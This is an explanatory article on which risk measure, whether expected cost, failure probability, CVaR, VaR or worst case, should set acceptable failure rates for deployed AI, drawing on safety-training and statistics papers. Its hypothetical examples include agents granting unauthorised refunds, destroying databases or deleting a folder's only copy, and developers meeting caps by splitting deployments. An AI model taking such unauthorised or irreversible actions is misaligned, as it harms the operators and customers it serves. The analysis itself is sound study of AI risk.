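# Which risk measure should define an acceptable failure rate for deployed AI

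## What is being measured when an AI failure rate is called acceptable?

An acceptable failure rate is a limit on how often, or how badly, an artificial intelligence (AI) system may go wrong once people are using it. All current AI systems sometimes go wrong. For example, a chatbot may state a falsehood, or an agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) may delete a file it should have kept. Developers can make such failures rarer but cannot rule them out, so a company, a customer or a regulator has to decide how much is tolerable. They usually express the limit as a number, which can describe the average harm, the probability of failure, the average of the worst outcomes, or the worst possible outcome. The choice of measure can change which of two systems ranks as safer.

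### Failure, harm and loss

A failure is an output or action of an AI system that breaks a stated requirement, whether or not harm follows. For example, if a shop forbids its AI customer-service agent to grant refunds above 200 dollars and the agent grants one of 900, that is a failure. It is still a failure if the shop's payment server rejects every refund above the limit, so that nobody loses money and no harm results.

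Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, writes the route from failure to loss as a product of three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × expected severity of the harm

All three factors refer to one unit of use, such as a single request, and to one configured system, meaning a model with its tools, permissions and safeguards. Most tests of a model estimate the first factor. The second depends on what surrounds the model, such as the payment server above, and a tester can measure it only by provoking failures and counting how many get through. Estimating the third requires evidence about consequences, which tests of the model do not provide.

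The second factor can make a large difference on its own. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026), an earlier paper built on the same chain, gives the example of a hypothetical lender whose AI handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each failure that causes harm costs $50,000 on average. If the lender approves loans almost automatically, 85% of failures cause harm, which makes 25.5 incidents and an expected loss of $1.275 million a month. If a person reviews every approval above $10,000, only 15% of failures cause harm, which makes 4.5 incidents and an expected loss of $225,000 a month. The failure rate is 3% in both cases, so a limit on the failure rate alone cannot distinguish between them.

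Srivastava and Sah assumed that harm requires a failure. Srivastava's later paper drops that assumption because harm can also happen in two other ways. A system can meet every requirement and still hurt someone because whoever wrote the requirements overlooked something, or a person can misuse the system for a purpose its developer did not intend. The expected loss from misuse is the probability of an attempt, times the probability that the attempt gets past the safeguards, times the severity. The probability of an attempt changes as people adapt to the system and its safeguards. Whether a harmful event counts as a failure therefore depends on how broadly the developer wrote the requirements. A chatbot that explains to a user how to make a weapon has failed only if its developer required it to refuse. Otherwise it has worked as specified, and the event will not appear in any failure rate.

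Loss is the size of the harm in money, injuries or another stated unit, and it is zero when nothing goes wrong. Money is a convenient unit because amounts can be added together, but some harms have no defensible price. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for comparing deployed language models, describes an assistant that must rewrite a meeting note and decide whether to carry out an action on a customer's account. If it gets the note wrong, the user rewrites a sentence by hand, but if it gets the account request wrong, it may carry out an action that nobody authorised. An accuracy score averaged over the two tasks doesn't show this difference in harm.

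Abbas and colleagues sort failures into two groups. Mistaken refunds, wasted staff time and contractual penalties have a price, so they go into an average cost. Severe clinical errors and leaks of sensitive personal data can only be ranked by severity, so the operator caps the probability of each kind of failure, and no gain elsewhere can compensate for exceeding a cap. A single deployment can need both a limit on average cost and caps on the probability of specific failures.

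### The unit of exposure

A failure rate is measured per unit of exposure, such as a query, task, user, hour, deployment or year. The choice of unit can change the apparent size of a problem several times over. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, while about 0.01% of messages do. Gizmodo calculated that these percentages amount to roughly 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week. The figures measure how often sensitive situations arise, and ChatGPT may handle most of them well. But a failure rate depends on its unit in the same way, so someone could choose a unit that makes the rate look small.

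The measured failure rate also depends on how many times each request is tried. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer sampled per request, two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers sampled per request, Llama produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The two models therefore look equally safe when judged on single answers, but not when judged on the risk from a persistent user. Query volume matters for the same reason. At a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output means about one such output a day.

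Srivastava therefore requires a unit and a denominator for every rate or loss. The method also separates decisions affected by a failure from decisions in which harm followed. The invented lender has 30 affected decisions each month in both arrangements, but harm follows in 25.5 of them in one and 4.5 in the other. Losses must also be measured against what would have happened without the AI. A loss can therefore be negative, for instance when an AI makes fewer costly errors than the clerks it replaced.

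### Four ways to turn losses into one number

Once the unit of exposure is settled, the possible losses and their probabilities make up a loss distribution. The loss is zero for nearly every query. A risk measure is a rule that turns this distribution into one number, and a limit is the highest value that number may take.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) explains the idea with a fictional Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner must give the agency a deposit to cover the costs the robot might cause. A risk-neutral agency asks for the average cost, while an extremely cautious one asks for the largest possible cost. The robot and its loss distribution are the same in both cases, and only the rule for setting the deposit differs.

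Four such rules recur in debates about AI:

- Expected cost is the probability-weighted average loss. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would happily ride in a self-driving car after hearing that, on average, it does not crash.
- The probability of failure is the chance that one unit of exposure brings a failure. A limit on it, or on the probability of a loss above a set size, is a chance constraint.
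- Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst 1 minus α of outcomes. The tail level α is a number near 1, so α = 0.99 refers to the worst 1%.
- The worst case is the largest loss in a stated set of outcomes. A worst-case bound must hold for everything in its set, which may also consist of inputs or probability distributions. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car with the sole goal of never crashing would never leave the garage.

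*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) applies a chance constraint to the fine-tuning of language models. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a new task, and it can weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. The method aims to limit drops in safety beyond a set threshold to a small share of the safety examples, 5% in the main experiments. The threshold and the share are set separately, and the size of a drop beyond the threshold doesn't affect the constraint.

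Two imaginary systems show how far the four measures can diverge. Both serve one million queries a day. System A might be a shopping assistant that mistakenly grants small refunds, causing a 10-dollar loss with probability 1 in 1,000 per query. System B might be an agent that destroys a customer's database, causing a 1-million-dollar loss with probability 1 in 100 million per query. Each system costs an average of 1 cent per query, or 10,000 dollars a day, but A fails about 1,000 times a day and B fails about once every 100 days.

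| Measure, per query | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 cent | 1 cent | Neither |
| Probability of failure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | B, by a factor of 100,000 |
| CVaR at α = 0.99 | 1 dollar | 1 dollar | Neither |
| CVaR at α = 0.9999 | 10 dollars | 100 dollars | A, by a factor of 10 |
| Worst case | 10 dollars | 1 million dollars | A, by a factor of 100,000 |

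CVaR has two rows because its result depends on the tail level α. The two systems are equal over the worst 1% of queries, but B is ten times worse over the worst 0.01%. Simeone's lecture notes, *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), show that CVaR approaches the worst case as the tail shrinks. Whoever picks α therefore decides how close the limit is to the worst case.

The figures in the table also depend on the unit of exposure. A fails at least once almost every day, and B fails on about one day in a hundred. Measuring per day therefore reduces B's advantage in the probability of failure from a factor of 100,000 to about 100, even though neither system has changed.

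### Which measure, what level, what evidence

Anyone who sets a limit has to choose a measure, choose a level for it, and decide what evidence will show that a system meets that level. People can easily confuse these decisions. For example, "the model fails less than 0.1% of the time" sounds like a report of evidence, but it also relies on a choice of measure (the probability of failure) and implies that 0.1% is good enough.

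Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue for separating the choice of an acceptable failure rate from the testing of whether a system meets it. In their scheme, a public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. They regard this as a value judgement with consequences for legal liability. Engineers then use statistical tests to compute an upper bound on the system's true failure rate and compare it with the authority's figure. The scheme has no separate stage for choosing a risk measure because Levy and Perl follow aviation in taking the probability of failure as given. They also observe that no major regulatory framework for AI sets a numerical level of acceptable risk.

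Each risk measure requires different evidence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, concludes that no type of constraint is always best. Chance constraints need credible probabilities, CVaR needs an estimate of the tail, and robust planning, which guards against the worst member of a set, needs a justified set. For example, a tester who ran a million queries through each of Systems A and B would count about 1,000 failures in A. In B, the tester would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and so no evidence of the million-dollar loss.

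Test material can also make failures look more common than they are in ordinary use. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards in 91% of an evaluation built from conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. The remaining 9% therefore does not estimate how often the model fails per conversation in ordinary use, and it would not make sense to compare it with a limit on that rate.

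Even with better evidence, we would still need to choose a measure, because the same results can meet one limit and break another. For example, only System B meets a cap of 1 failure in 10,000 queries, but only System A meets a rule that no query may cost more than 100,000 dollars.

Real systems often differ less starkly. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three models, two of them among the eleven, scored the harm in each answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average harm score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher average over its worst 5% of prompts (3.782 against 3.499). The gap is small, and *SHARP* could not statistically distinguish some models ranked next to each other. The average and the tail put all eleven models in the same order except for this pair.

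Even when two risk measures rank systems in the same order, a system can meet a limit under one measure and exceed it under the other. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained software to steer simulated robots past hazards, with a limit of 25 safety violations per episode. They tried nine combinations of training method and task, and only one met the limit on average, with a mean of 19 violations. In the worst 10% of its test episodes, that combination averaged 139 violations, more than five times the limit.

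## Is average harm enough as a target?

There are good reasons to use average harm as a target, even though the robot controller that met its limit only on average makes it look like a poor one. Economists often judge public projects by expected cost, and AI researchers have used expected cost both to train models and to account for the cost of running them. These reasons apply only to some kinds of failure.

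### The case for expected cost

Average losses can be added together. If one agent loses an average of 200 dollars a day and another loses 300, together they average 500, even if they run on the same model and always fail on the same days. A company can therefore set a limit for each team and add the limits to get its total. Failure probabilities are harder to combine. If two agents each fail on 10% of days, at least one fails on between 10% and 20% of days, depending on how often their failures coincide.

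An average also puts harm and benefit on one scale. An extra check that costs 1 cent per query is worth having if it cuts the average loss by 3 cents, but if it cuts the loss by only half a cent, the money would do more good elsewhere. A cap on the probability of failure provides no such way to decide when to stop adding checks.

When losses are small and numerous, the average is also a good forecast. System A, the imaginary shopping assistant, loses an average of 10,000 dollars a day through about 1,000 mistaken refunds. If its failures are independent, the standard deviation of its daily total is about 316 dollars, or 3% of the average. System B, the agent that occasionally destroys a database, has the same average daily loss, but its standard deviation is about 100,000 dollars. Even over a year, the standard deviation of B's total is about half its average.

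### Spreading a loss over many people

In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government should judge a public investment only by its expected return and ignore its risk. Gardner (1979) explains in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* that their result comes from spreading the risk of a single project over many people. It does not require the government to have many projects whose gains and losses cancel out.

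The result holds because the burden of a small risk grows with the square of the amount at stake. If n people share a loss equally, each person's burden falls to about 1/n² of what a single bearer would face, so their combined burden falls to about 1/n. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives an example of an unshared loss. A household consumes 100 units a year and has a 20% chance of a flood that would cost it 90 of them. The expected damage is 18, but a household with modest risk aversion would pay 42.5 to remove the risk, and the difference of 24.5 is the risk premium. If 100 such households agreed to share that one loss, each would pay 0.9 in the event of a flood. The total expected damage would still be 18, but the standard approximation for small risks puts their combined risk premium at about 0.08, so the expected damage would be almost the whole cost.

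Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, set out the conditions behind the result:

- The government collects all the gains and pays all the costs, then distributes the net result through taxes.
- The project's returns are independent of people's other income.
- Each person's share shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

They conclude that these conditions rarely hold. Returns on infrastructure, for instance, rise and fall with national income. Arrow and Lind had stated the independence condition, but many readers overlooked it. *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* (Gollier, 2025) estimates what governments lose by evaluating all projects with one discount rate, regardless of how each project's returns move with the economy. In the model, the loss is equivalent to a permanent 15% to 45% cut in consumption, depending on the rate.

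Some AI failures come close to meeting the conditions. If a shop reimburses every customer who receives a wrong order and recovers the money through slightly higher prices, each customer bears a tiny share of the loss. But a patient who receives a wrong dose because of a clinical assistant's error bears the injury alone, and compensation spreads only the financial part. If a faulty control system cuts off a city's electricity, every resident bears the harm in full, so a larger population increases the total harm without reducing each resident's share.

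### Average cost as a training constraint

Developers can also build a limit on average harm into training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It uses crowdworkers' separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness to train one model to predict each. The reward model scores an answer's helpfulness, R. The cost model scores its harmfulness, C, which is positive for harmful answers, negative for harmless ones and zero on the boundary.

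Dai and colleagues started from the requirement that C be at most zero for every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for everything a model might write, so they put the limit on the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

E stands for the average over prompts and answers, and d is a setting that makes the limit stricter or looser. To enforce the limit, the training process subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is E[C] + d times a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the model at the current λ and adjusting λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives the adjustment explicitly:

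ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + step size × λ(old) × (E[C] + d)

Suppose λ is 1 and the step size is 0.1. If the average cost is 2 points above the limit, λ rises to 1.22, and the next round of training penalizes harmful answers more heavily. If it is 2 points below, λ falls to 0.82, and training gives more relative weight to helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small model of that period, and later researchers have built on their work. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes its answer. But the multiplier only pushes a model towards the limit, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets that limit. The cost model's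 scores also don't measure losses in dollars or injuries, so even when a model meets the limit, its average harm in the real world is unknown.

### Average cost in deployment accounting

The RADE framework of Abbas and colleagues applies expected cost to a system in use. It counts the following for each request:

cost = computing + retries + human review + sum of (probability of each priced failure × its damage)

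Suppose a support assistant sometimes places a wrong order, which costs 40 dollars to fix. With a cheaper model, each request costs 2 cents in computing, 0.1 cents in retries and 6 cents in human review. One request in 1,000 leads to a wrong order, which adds 4 cents per request on average and brings the total to 12.1 cents. A stronger model costs 5 cents in computing, 0.1 cents in retries and 3 cents in review. One request in 5,000 leads to a wrong order, which adds 0.8 cents on average and brings the total to 8.9 cents. The stronger model therefore costs less overall, despite its higher computing cost.

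RADE then subtracts this cost from the value of the completed work. Abbas and colleagues explain why they subtract rather than divide. One system costs 1 cent per request and completes 20% of requests, while another costs 10 cents per request and completes 90%. Each completed request is worth 1 dollar. Dividing value by cost favours the first system, by 20 to 9, but subtracting favours the second, which an operator would prefer because it yields 80 cents per request after costs rather than 19.

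The framework compares systems this way only if they stay within its caps on failures that have no defensible price. Abbas and colleagues require more for a defensible price than the ability to put a number on a harm, and by default they cap harms to people who never accepted the risk. For priced failures, the damage must include what users and third parties lose, since otherwise a system could look efficient because its victims are cheap to compensate. They also want people other than the operator to help set the prices and caps, because an operator benefits from low prices and loose caps. RADE is a conceptual proposal, and they have not tested it on a running system.

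### Safe answers can offset harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem with Safe RLHF called safety compensation. Suppose a model answers two prompts with cost scores of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. In one experiment, the researchers started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

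Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces C with max(C, 0), so a harmless answer scores zero and earns no credit. The two answers above then average +2.5, and the penalty applies. Peng and colleagues compared the result with Safe RLHF on two small models, using the cost model and GPT-4 as judges on different sets of prompts:

| Share of safe answers | Before safety training | Safe RLHF | RePO |
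|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, cost model | 44.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | 23.7% | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, cost model | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca had an average cost of −12.5, far below zero, but the same cost model rated more than 9% of its answers unsafe. RePO did better according to both the cost model and GPT-4, without reducing helpfulness, but GPT-4 still classified 28% of the RePO version of Alpaca's answers as unsafe.

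A defender of expected cost can accept all of this, because the average of max(C, 0) is also an expected cost. The mistake was giving credit for answers that prevented no harm, rather than only for those that did. A polite reply to a request for a recipe doesn't help someone who received dangerous medical advice.

The placement of the zero floor also matters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies it after averaging, so the penalty disappears whenever the average is within the limit. Scores of −10 and +5 average −2.5, so with a limit of zero this method imposes no penalty. The paper defends limiting the average by arguing that enforcing a limit on every answer would make training brittle.

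Removing the credits doesn't stop a developer from trading one harm against another. If the limit on the average of max(C, 0) is zero, no answer may be harmful. But any achievable limit is probably above zero, which lets a developer offset one severe failure by removing many minor ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that the average gives the worst outcomes no more weight than any others.

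The natural reply is to weight severe harms more heavily before averaging. In the OECD's flood example, the household's risk aversion multiplies the expected damage by about 2.3. Applying the same factor to System B's million-dollar losses would raise its cost from 1 cent to 2.3 cents per query, while System A would stay at 1 cent. The weighted average would then favour A, and it could still be summed across queries.

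But with any finite weight, enough minor harms can still outweigh a severe one. If one severe injury counts as much as 100,000 mistaken refunds, preventing 100,001 refunds justifies an injury. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a separate cap on injuries. Average harm can also be low even when the failure rate is much higher for speakers of one language. Abbas and colleagues therefore require their caps to hold for each affected group.

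### A few losses can dominate the total

Averages are harder to use when losses have a heavy tail, which means that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The usual model is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is m, the probability that a loss exceeds x is:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^k for x ≥ m

The tail exponent k determines how quickly large losses become rare. A loss above 10m has a probability of 1 in 100 when k = 2 and 1 in 10 when k = 1. The mean loss is the integral of P(loss > x) over all x from 0 upwards. The range from 0 to m contributes m, and if k is greater than 1, the range above m contributes m/(k − 1), so the mean is km/(k − 1). As k falls towards 1, the mean grows without bound, and for k of 1 or less it is infinite.

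Real losses are always finite, because no AI failure can destroy more money than there is in the world. But Chen and Wang (2024) warn in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that putting a cap on a model with an infinite mean can give unstable or misleading results. The following table shows why, using the average loss per incident under different caps and assuming a smallest loss of 1,000 dollars.

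| Tail exponent | Cap of $1 million | Cap of $1 billion | Cap of $1 trillion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1.1 | $6,000 | $8,500 | $9,700 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $7,900 | $14,800 | $21,700 | Infinite |
| 0.7 | $24,100 | $208,000 | $1.67 million | Infinite |

At an exponent of 2, the cap makes no difference to the average loss. At 0.7, the average depends almost entirely on the cap, although half of all losses are below 2,700 dollars whichever cap applies. An average estimated from 1,000 past incidents would usually be far too low. There is a 94% chance that none of them would have caused a loss above 1 billion dollars, yet with a cap of 1 trillion, the amounts by which losses exceed 1 billion make up seven-eighths of the average.

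*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) finds the same pattern in a model fitted to war deaths. For conflicts with more than 10,000 victims, the average in simulated samples was 9.1 million deaths, while the estimated true mean was about 31 million. About 96% of these conflicts fell below the mean.

The exponent for losses from AI failures is unknown, but some related losses have very heavy tails. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and of 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, which include errors and fraud. Six of the eight bank business lines had exponents below 1, though only two significantly so. AI agents that handle payments or administer computer networks could cause losses of both kinds.

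Heavy tails also undermine the argument for spreading losses. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that when independent Pareto losses have no finite mean, sharing them makes a large loss more likely for everyone in the pool. Suppose two firms each face a Pareto loss with exponent 1. A firm that bears its own loss has a 10% chance of losing more than 10 times the minimum. If the firms split both losses equally, each has an 11.5% chance. Sharing halves each loss but exposes each firm to two of them, and with such a heavy tail the second effect is stronger. The same holds at every level of loss, and when losses are rare. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes extensions to losses with different exponents. Capping each loss restores a finite mean, but sharing still raises each firm's chance of exceeding any level up to half the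 cap.

An analyst can estimate the tail exponent and a credible upper bound on losses, then calculate the mean from them. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* considers this more reliable than averaging the sample. The method works well when the exponent is comfortably above 1. Near 1, a small error in the exponent changes the mean a lot. Without an upper bound, the mean is 6 times the smallest loss at an exponent of 1.2 and 11 times at 1.1. *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) adds that estimates from samples tend to make tails look thinner than they are.

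The other reply is to cap the loss, for instance by having a payment server reject any transfer above 200 dollars. The average then depends on a limit the operator enforces rather than on a guess about the tail. Some harms, such as the spread of leaked medical records, can't be capped this way.

Giving severe losses more weight makes this problem worse. Squaring each loss, for example, halves the tail exponent. Losses with an exponent of 1.5 have a finite mean, but their squares have an exponent of 0.75 and no finite mean. Weights that help with occasional severe harms of known size can therefore leave no finite average when the tail is heavy.

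### Some losses cannot be undone

Judging a system by its average loss over time assumes that its operator will survive large losses and have time to recover. Suppose a small firm runs System B, earns 20,000 dollars a day from it and pays the money out to its owners. The expected loss is 10,000 dollars a day, so the system looks profitable on average. But if the firm cannot survive a million-dollar loss, it has only a 2.6% chance of still being in business after a year.

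Insurance can solve this problem. An insurer that covers thousands of such firms, whose failures are independent, can pay for each destroyed database out of the premiums. Average harm is then a sound guide for the insurer, and also for each firm, because the premium is based on it. Insurance cannot help if the same failure hits most of the firms at once, or if money cannot replace what they lost.

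Defenders of expected cost can also reply that a permanent loss is just a larger loss, because it includes everything that would have followed. At a discount rate of 3.5%, destroying a database that would have earned $1 million a year indefinitely should count as a loss of about $29 million. This is right in principle, but the result depends heavily on the discount rate. Gollier reports that the British government uses 3.5% and that the US budget office chose 2% in 2023. At 2%, the loss is $50 million.

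A full calculation must also include the option of waiting. Suppose an agent could delete old records and save $600 in storage over the next year. There is a 5% chance that the records will be needed for an audit, and not having them would then cost $10,000. Deleting them now has an expected gain of $100, so an agent that compares only deleting with keeping will delete them. If it waits a month, it gives up $50 of the savings but learns whether there will be an audit. It can then delete the records only if nobody needs them, which raises the expected gain to about $520. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and the OECD notes that the precautionary principle can be understood in these terms.

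Expected cost can account for irreversible losses when the analyst can list the possible later uses, estimate their probabilities and put a price on them. It cannot account for a death or a leaked medical history until someone decides what these are worth. Counting expected deaths, as some industries do, avoids setting a price but still allows one death to offset another. Abbas and colleagues give irreversible actions a very low failure budget and require a separate check before the system carries them out.

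## What does a cap on the probability of failure leave out?

Abbas and colleagues' failure budget for irreversible actions limits a probability, not an average. xAI's cap on how often its models may answer restricted queries and aviation's limits on equipment failures do the same. To check such a cap, a tester only has to find out whether each loss exceeds a threshold. But the cap does not limit how far a loss may exceed that threshold.

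### Chance constraints and Value at Risk

A cap on the probability of a large loss is a chance constraint:

P(L > c) ≤ δ

L is the loss from one unit of exposure, c is the largest loss that does not count against the cap, and δ is the permitted probability. A cap on all failures, harmful or not, uses L = 1 for a failure, L = 0 otherwise, and c = 0.

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) developed the cap on the probability of failure for industrial planning under uncertainty. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes the cap as a compromise, because meeting a requirement in every situation could cost too much or be impossible.

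A chance constraint is also a limit on Value at Risk (VaR), a measure that banks use widely. VaR at tail level α is the smallest amount t for which P(L > t) ≤ 1 − α. When α = 1 − δ, a system meets the chance constraint exactly when its VaR is at most c. If the system meets the constraint, c satisfies the inequality that defines VaR, so the smallest amount that does so is at most c. Conversely, if VaR is at most c, a loss above c is no more likely than a loss above VaR, which has a probability of at most δ. At a tail level of 0.9999, VaR per query is 10 dollars for System A, the shopping assistant, and zero for System B, the agent that occasionally destroys a database.

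### Why the cap is easy to audit

An auditor can check a chance constraint by counting failures. Suppose a system fails on 2 of 1,000 independent test tasks. The standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, finds the highest failure probability that would still give a 5% chance of 2 or fewer failures. That probability is about 0.63%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true probability is no higher. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) uses an equivalent bound for simulated robots. The bound requires independent trials and a simulator that matches the real world, but no knowledge of how the losses are distributed.

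Average loss is harder to audit than the probability of failure. If a system has no failures in 1,000 trials, its failure probability is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Its average loss could still be as high as 0.3% of the largest possible loss, which is $3,000 if that loss is $1 million and $3 million if it is $1 billion. Vincent and colleagues note that without a prior limit on the tail, no finite sample can give an upper bound on the average or on CVaR, because a loss too rare to appear in the sample could still be large enough to dominate both.

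Counting can also show that a model breaks a cap. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes lower bounds on the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. Its algorithm uses the model's internal features to explore the most probable harmful continuations first. If the lower bound is above δ, the model exceeds the cap on that prompt.

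The cap also puts no explicit price on harm. A hospital can require leaks of medical records to be rarer than one in a million queries even if it cannot say how much preventing a leak is worth. But its choice of δ implies a price. Tightening the cap to one in 10 million would prevent up to 0.9 leaks per million queries. If the hospital declines to spend 50,000 dollars per million queries on this, it is valuing the prevention of a leak at less than about 56,000 dollars.

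### One query or every query

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) caps the probability of factual error for each query separately. The method samples many answers to the same question, counts the wrong ones, and releases an answer only after a statistical bound on the error rate falls below the cap. Otherwise the system gives no answer. This can take a lot of computing, because with a 10% cap and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 300 answers to one question even if none is wrong.

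Filtering by the model's confidence does not guarantee that the system meets the cap, though it would take fewer resources. Mohandas gives the example of a model that is wrong 10% of the time and reports the same confidence in right and wrong answers. Any threshold that lets answers through leaves their error rate at 10%.

A cap on the average error rate over all queries is weaker than a cap on the error rate for each query. If a model always answers one in every 1,000 queries wrongly and the rest correctly, its average error rate is 0.1%, but anyone who sends one of those queries will get a wrong answer.

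A joint chance constraint covers all n queries in a period at once:

P(L₁ ≤ c, L₂ ≤ c, …, Lₙ ≤ c) ≥ 1 − δ

*Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) is an early mathematical treatment of limits on the chance that any of several constraints is violated. A limit on the chance of any failure in a day can be much stricter than a cap on each query. At a million queries a day, a cap of 1 in 10,000 on each query permits an average of 100 failures a day. To keep the chance of any failure in a day below 1%, a system with independent failures needs a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million per query, which System B only just achieves.

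Even if failures are not independent, a developer can meet the joint constraint by capping each query's probability of failure at δ/n, because the chance of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. But a joint constraint doesn't limit how many failures occur on a bad day, since a day with one failure counts the same as a day with 1,000.

### Trading small failures for huge ones

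Suppose a regulator permits 1 failure in 10,000 queries. System A fails ten times as often as the cap allows, but its failures cost only 10,000 dollars a day. System B could fail 10,000 times more often than it does now and still comply. At that rate, it would destroy about 100 databases a day, which would cost 100 million dollars a day. A developer who replaced A with B at that higher failure rate would meet the cap but multiply the average loss by 10,000.

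Majumdar and Pavone make the same point about VaR with two robot controllers. The first costs 1, 2 or 3 units, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion units with the same probabilities. At a tail level of 0.7, VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR would choose the second.

An agent can make this mistake even when it knows all the probabilities. Simeone shows that the best action under VaR comes from choosing a set of situations that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, then guarding against the worst case in that set. Suppose a file-management agent knows there is a 97% chance that a folder is a duplicate and a 3% chance that it is the only copy. Archiving the folder costs 5 dollars. Deleting it costs nothing if it is a duplicate and 1 million dollars if it is not. With δ at 5%, the agent can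 leave the only-copy case out of its set, so it deletes the folder. Deleting has a VaR of zero but an expected loss of 30,000 dollars.

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models an investor who must keep the probability of ending below a certain level of wealth no higher than a set limit, and who can buy protection against each possible state of the market. The best strategy is to insure against moderate losses but leave the worst states uninsured, up to the permitted probability, because protection against those states costs most. When a large loss occurs, it is larger than it would have been without the cap. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that the possibility of sudden price jumps eases this problem by moving the investor closer to insuring every state.

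AI developers cannot choose so precisely which failures to leave in place, but they have a similar incentive. Suppose an accounting agent is allowed to fail on at most 100 of every million tasks. In every million tasks, it currently misfiles 100 invoices, at 50 dollars each, and sends 50 payments to the wrong recipient, at 100,000 dollars each. Its developer could meet the cap by halving the invoice errors, which would save 2,500 dollars, or by eliminating the wrong payments, which would save 5 million dollars. If the invoice errors are easier to fix, a developer who only has to meet the cap will fix those.

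### Where the line falls

The choice of c can reverse the ranking of two systems. With c at 5 dollars, System A fails once in 1,000 queries, far more often than B. With c at 20 dollars, A never fails, so B is worse. The unit of exposure also matters. An agent that makes ten mistaken payments of 99 dollars during one task stays under a limit of 100 dollars per payment but exceeds a limit of 100 dollars per task.

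For language models, whether an answer counts as a failure often depends on a judge's verdict. Under a 10% cap on unsafe answers, Peng and colleagues' safety-trained version of Alpaca would pass according to one of two judges and fail according to the other, although they judged answers to different prompts.

### Merging two deployments

Suppose two independent deployments each have a 4% chance of losing 100 units in a year. Each has a 95% VaR of zero, because its chance of a loss is below 5%. If one company takes over both, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. The merged business therefore has a 95% VaR of 100, although neither deployment has changed.

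VaR thus lacks subadditivity, the property that the risk of a total is never more than the sum of the separate risks. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) made subadditivity one of its four requirements for a coherent risk measure. When a measure lacks it, a company can evade a cap by dividing its business. If a regulator licenses 20 such deployments separately, each has a VaR of zero, but together they have a 56% chance of at least one loss and a 95% VaR of 200.

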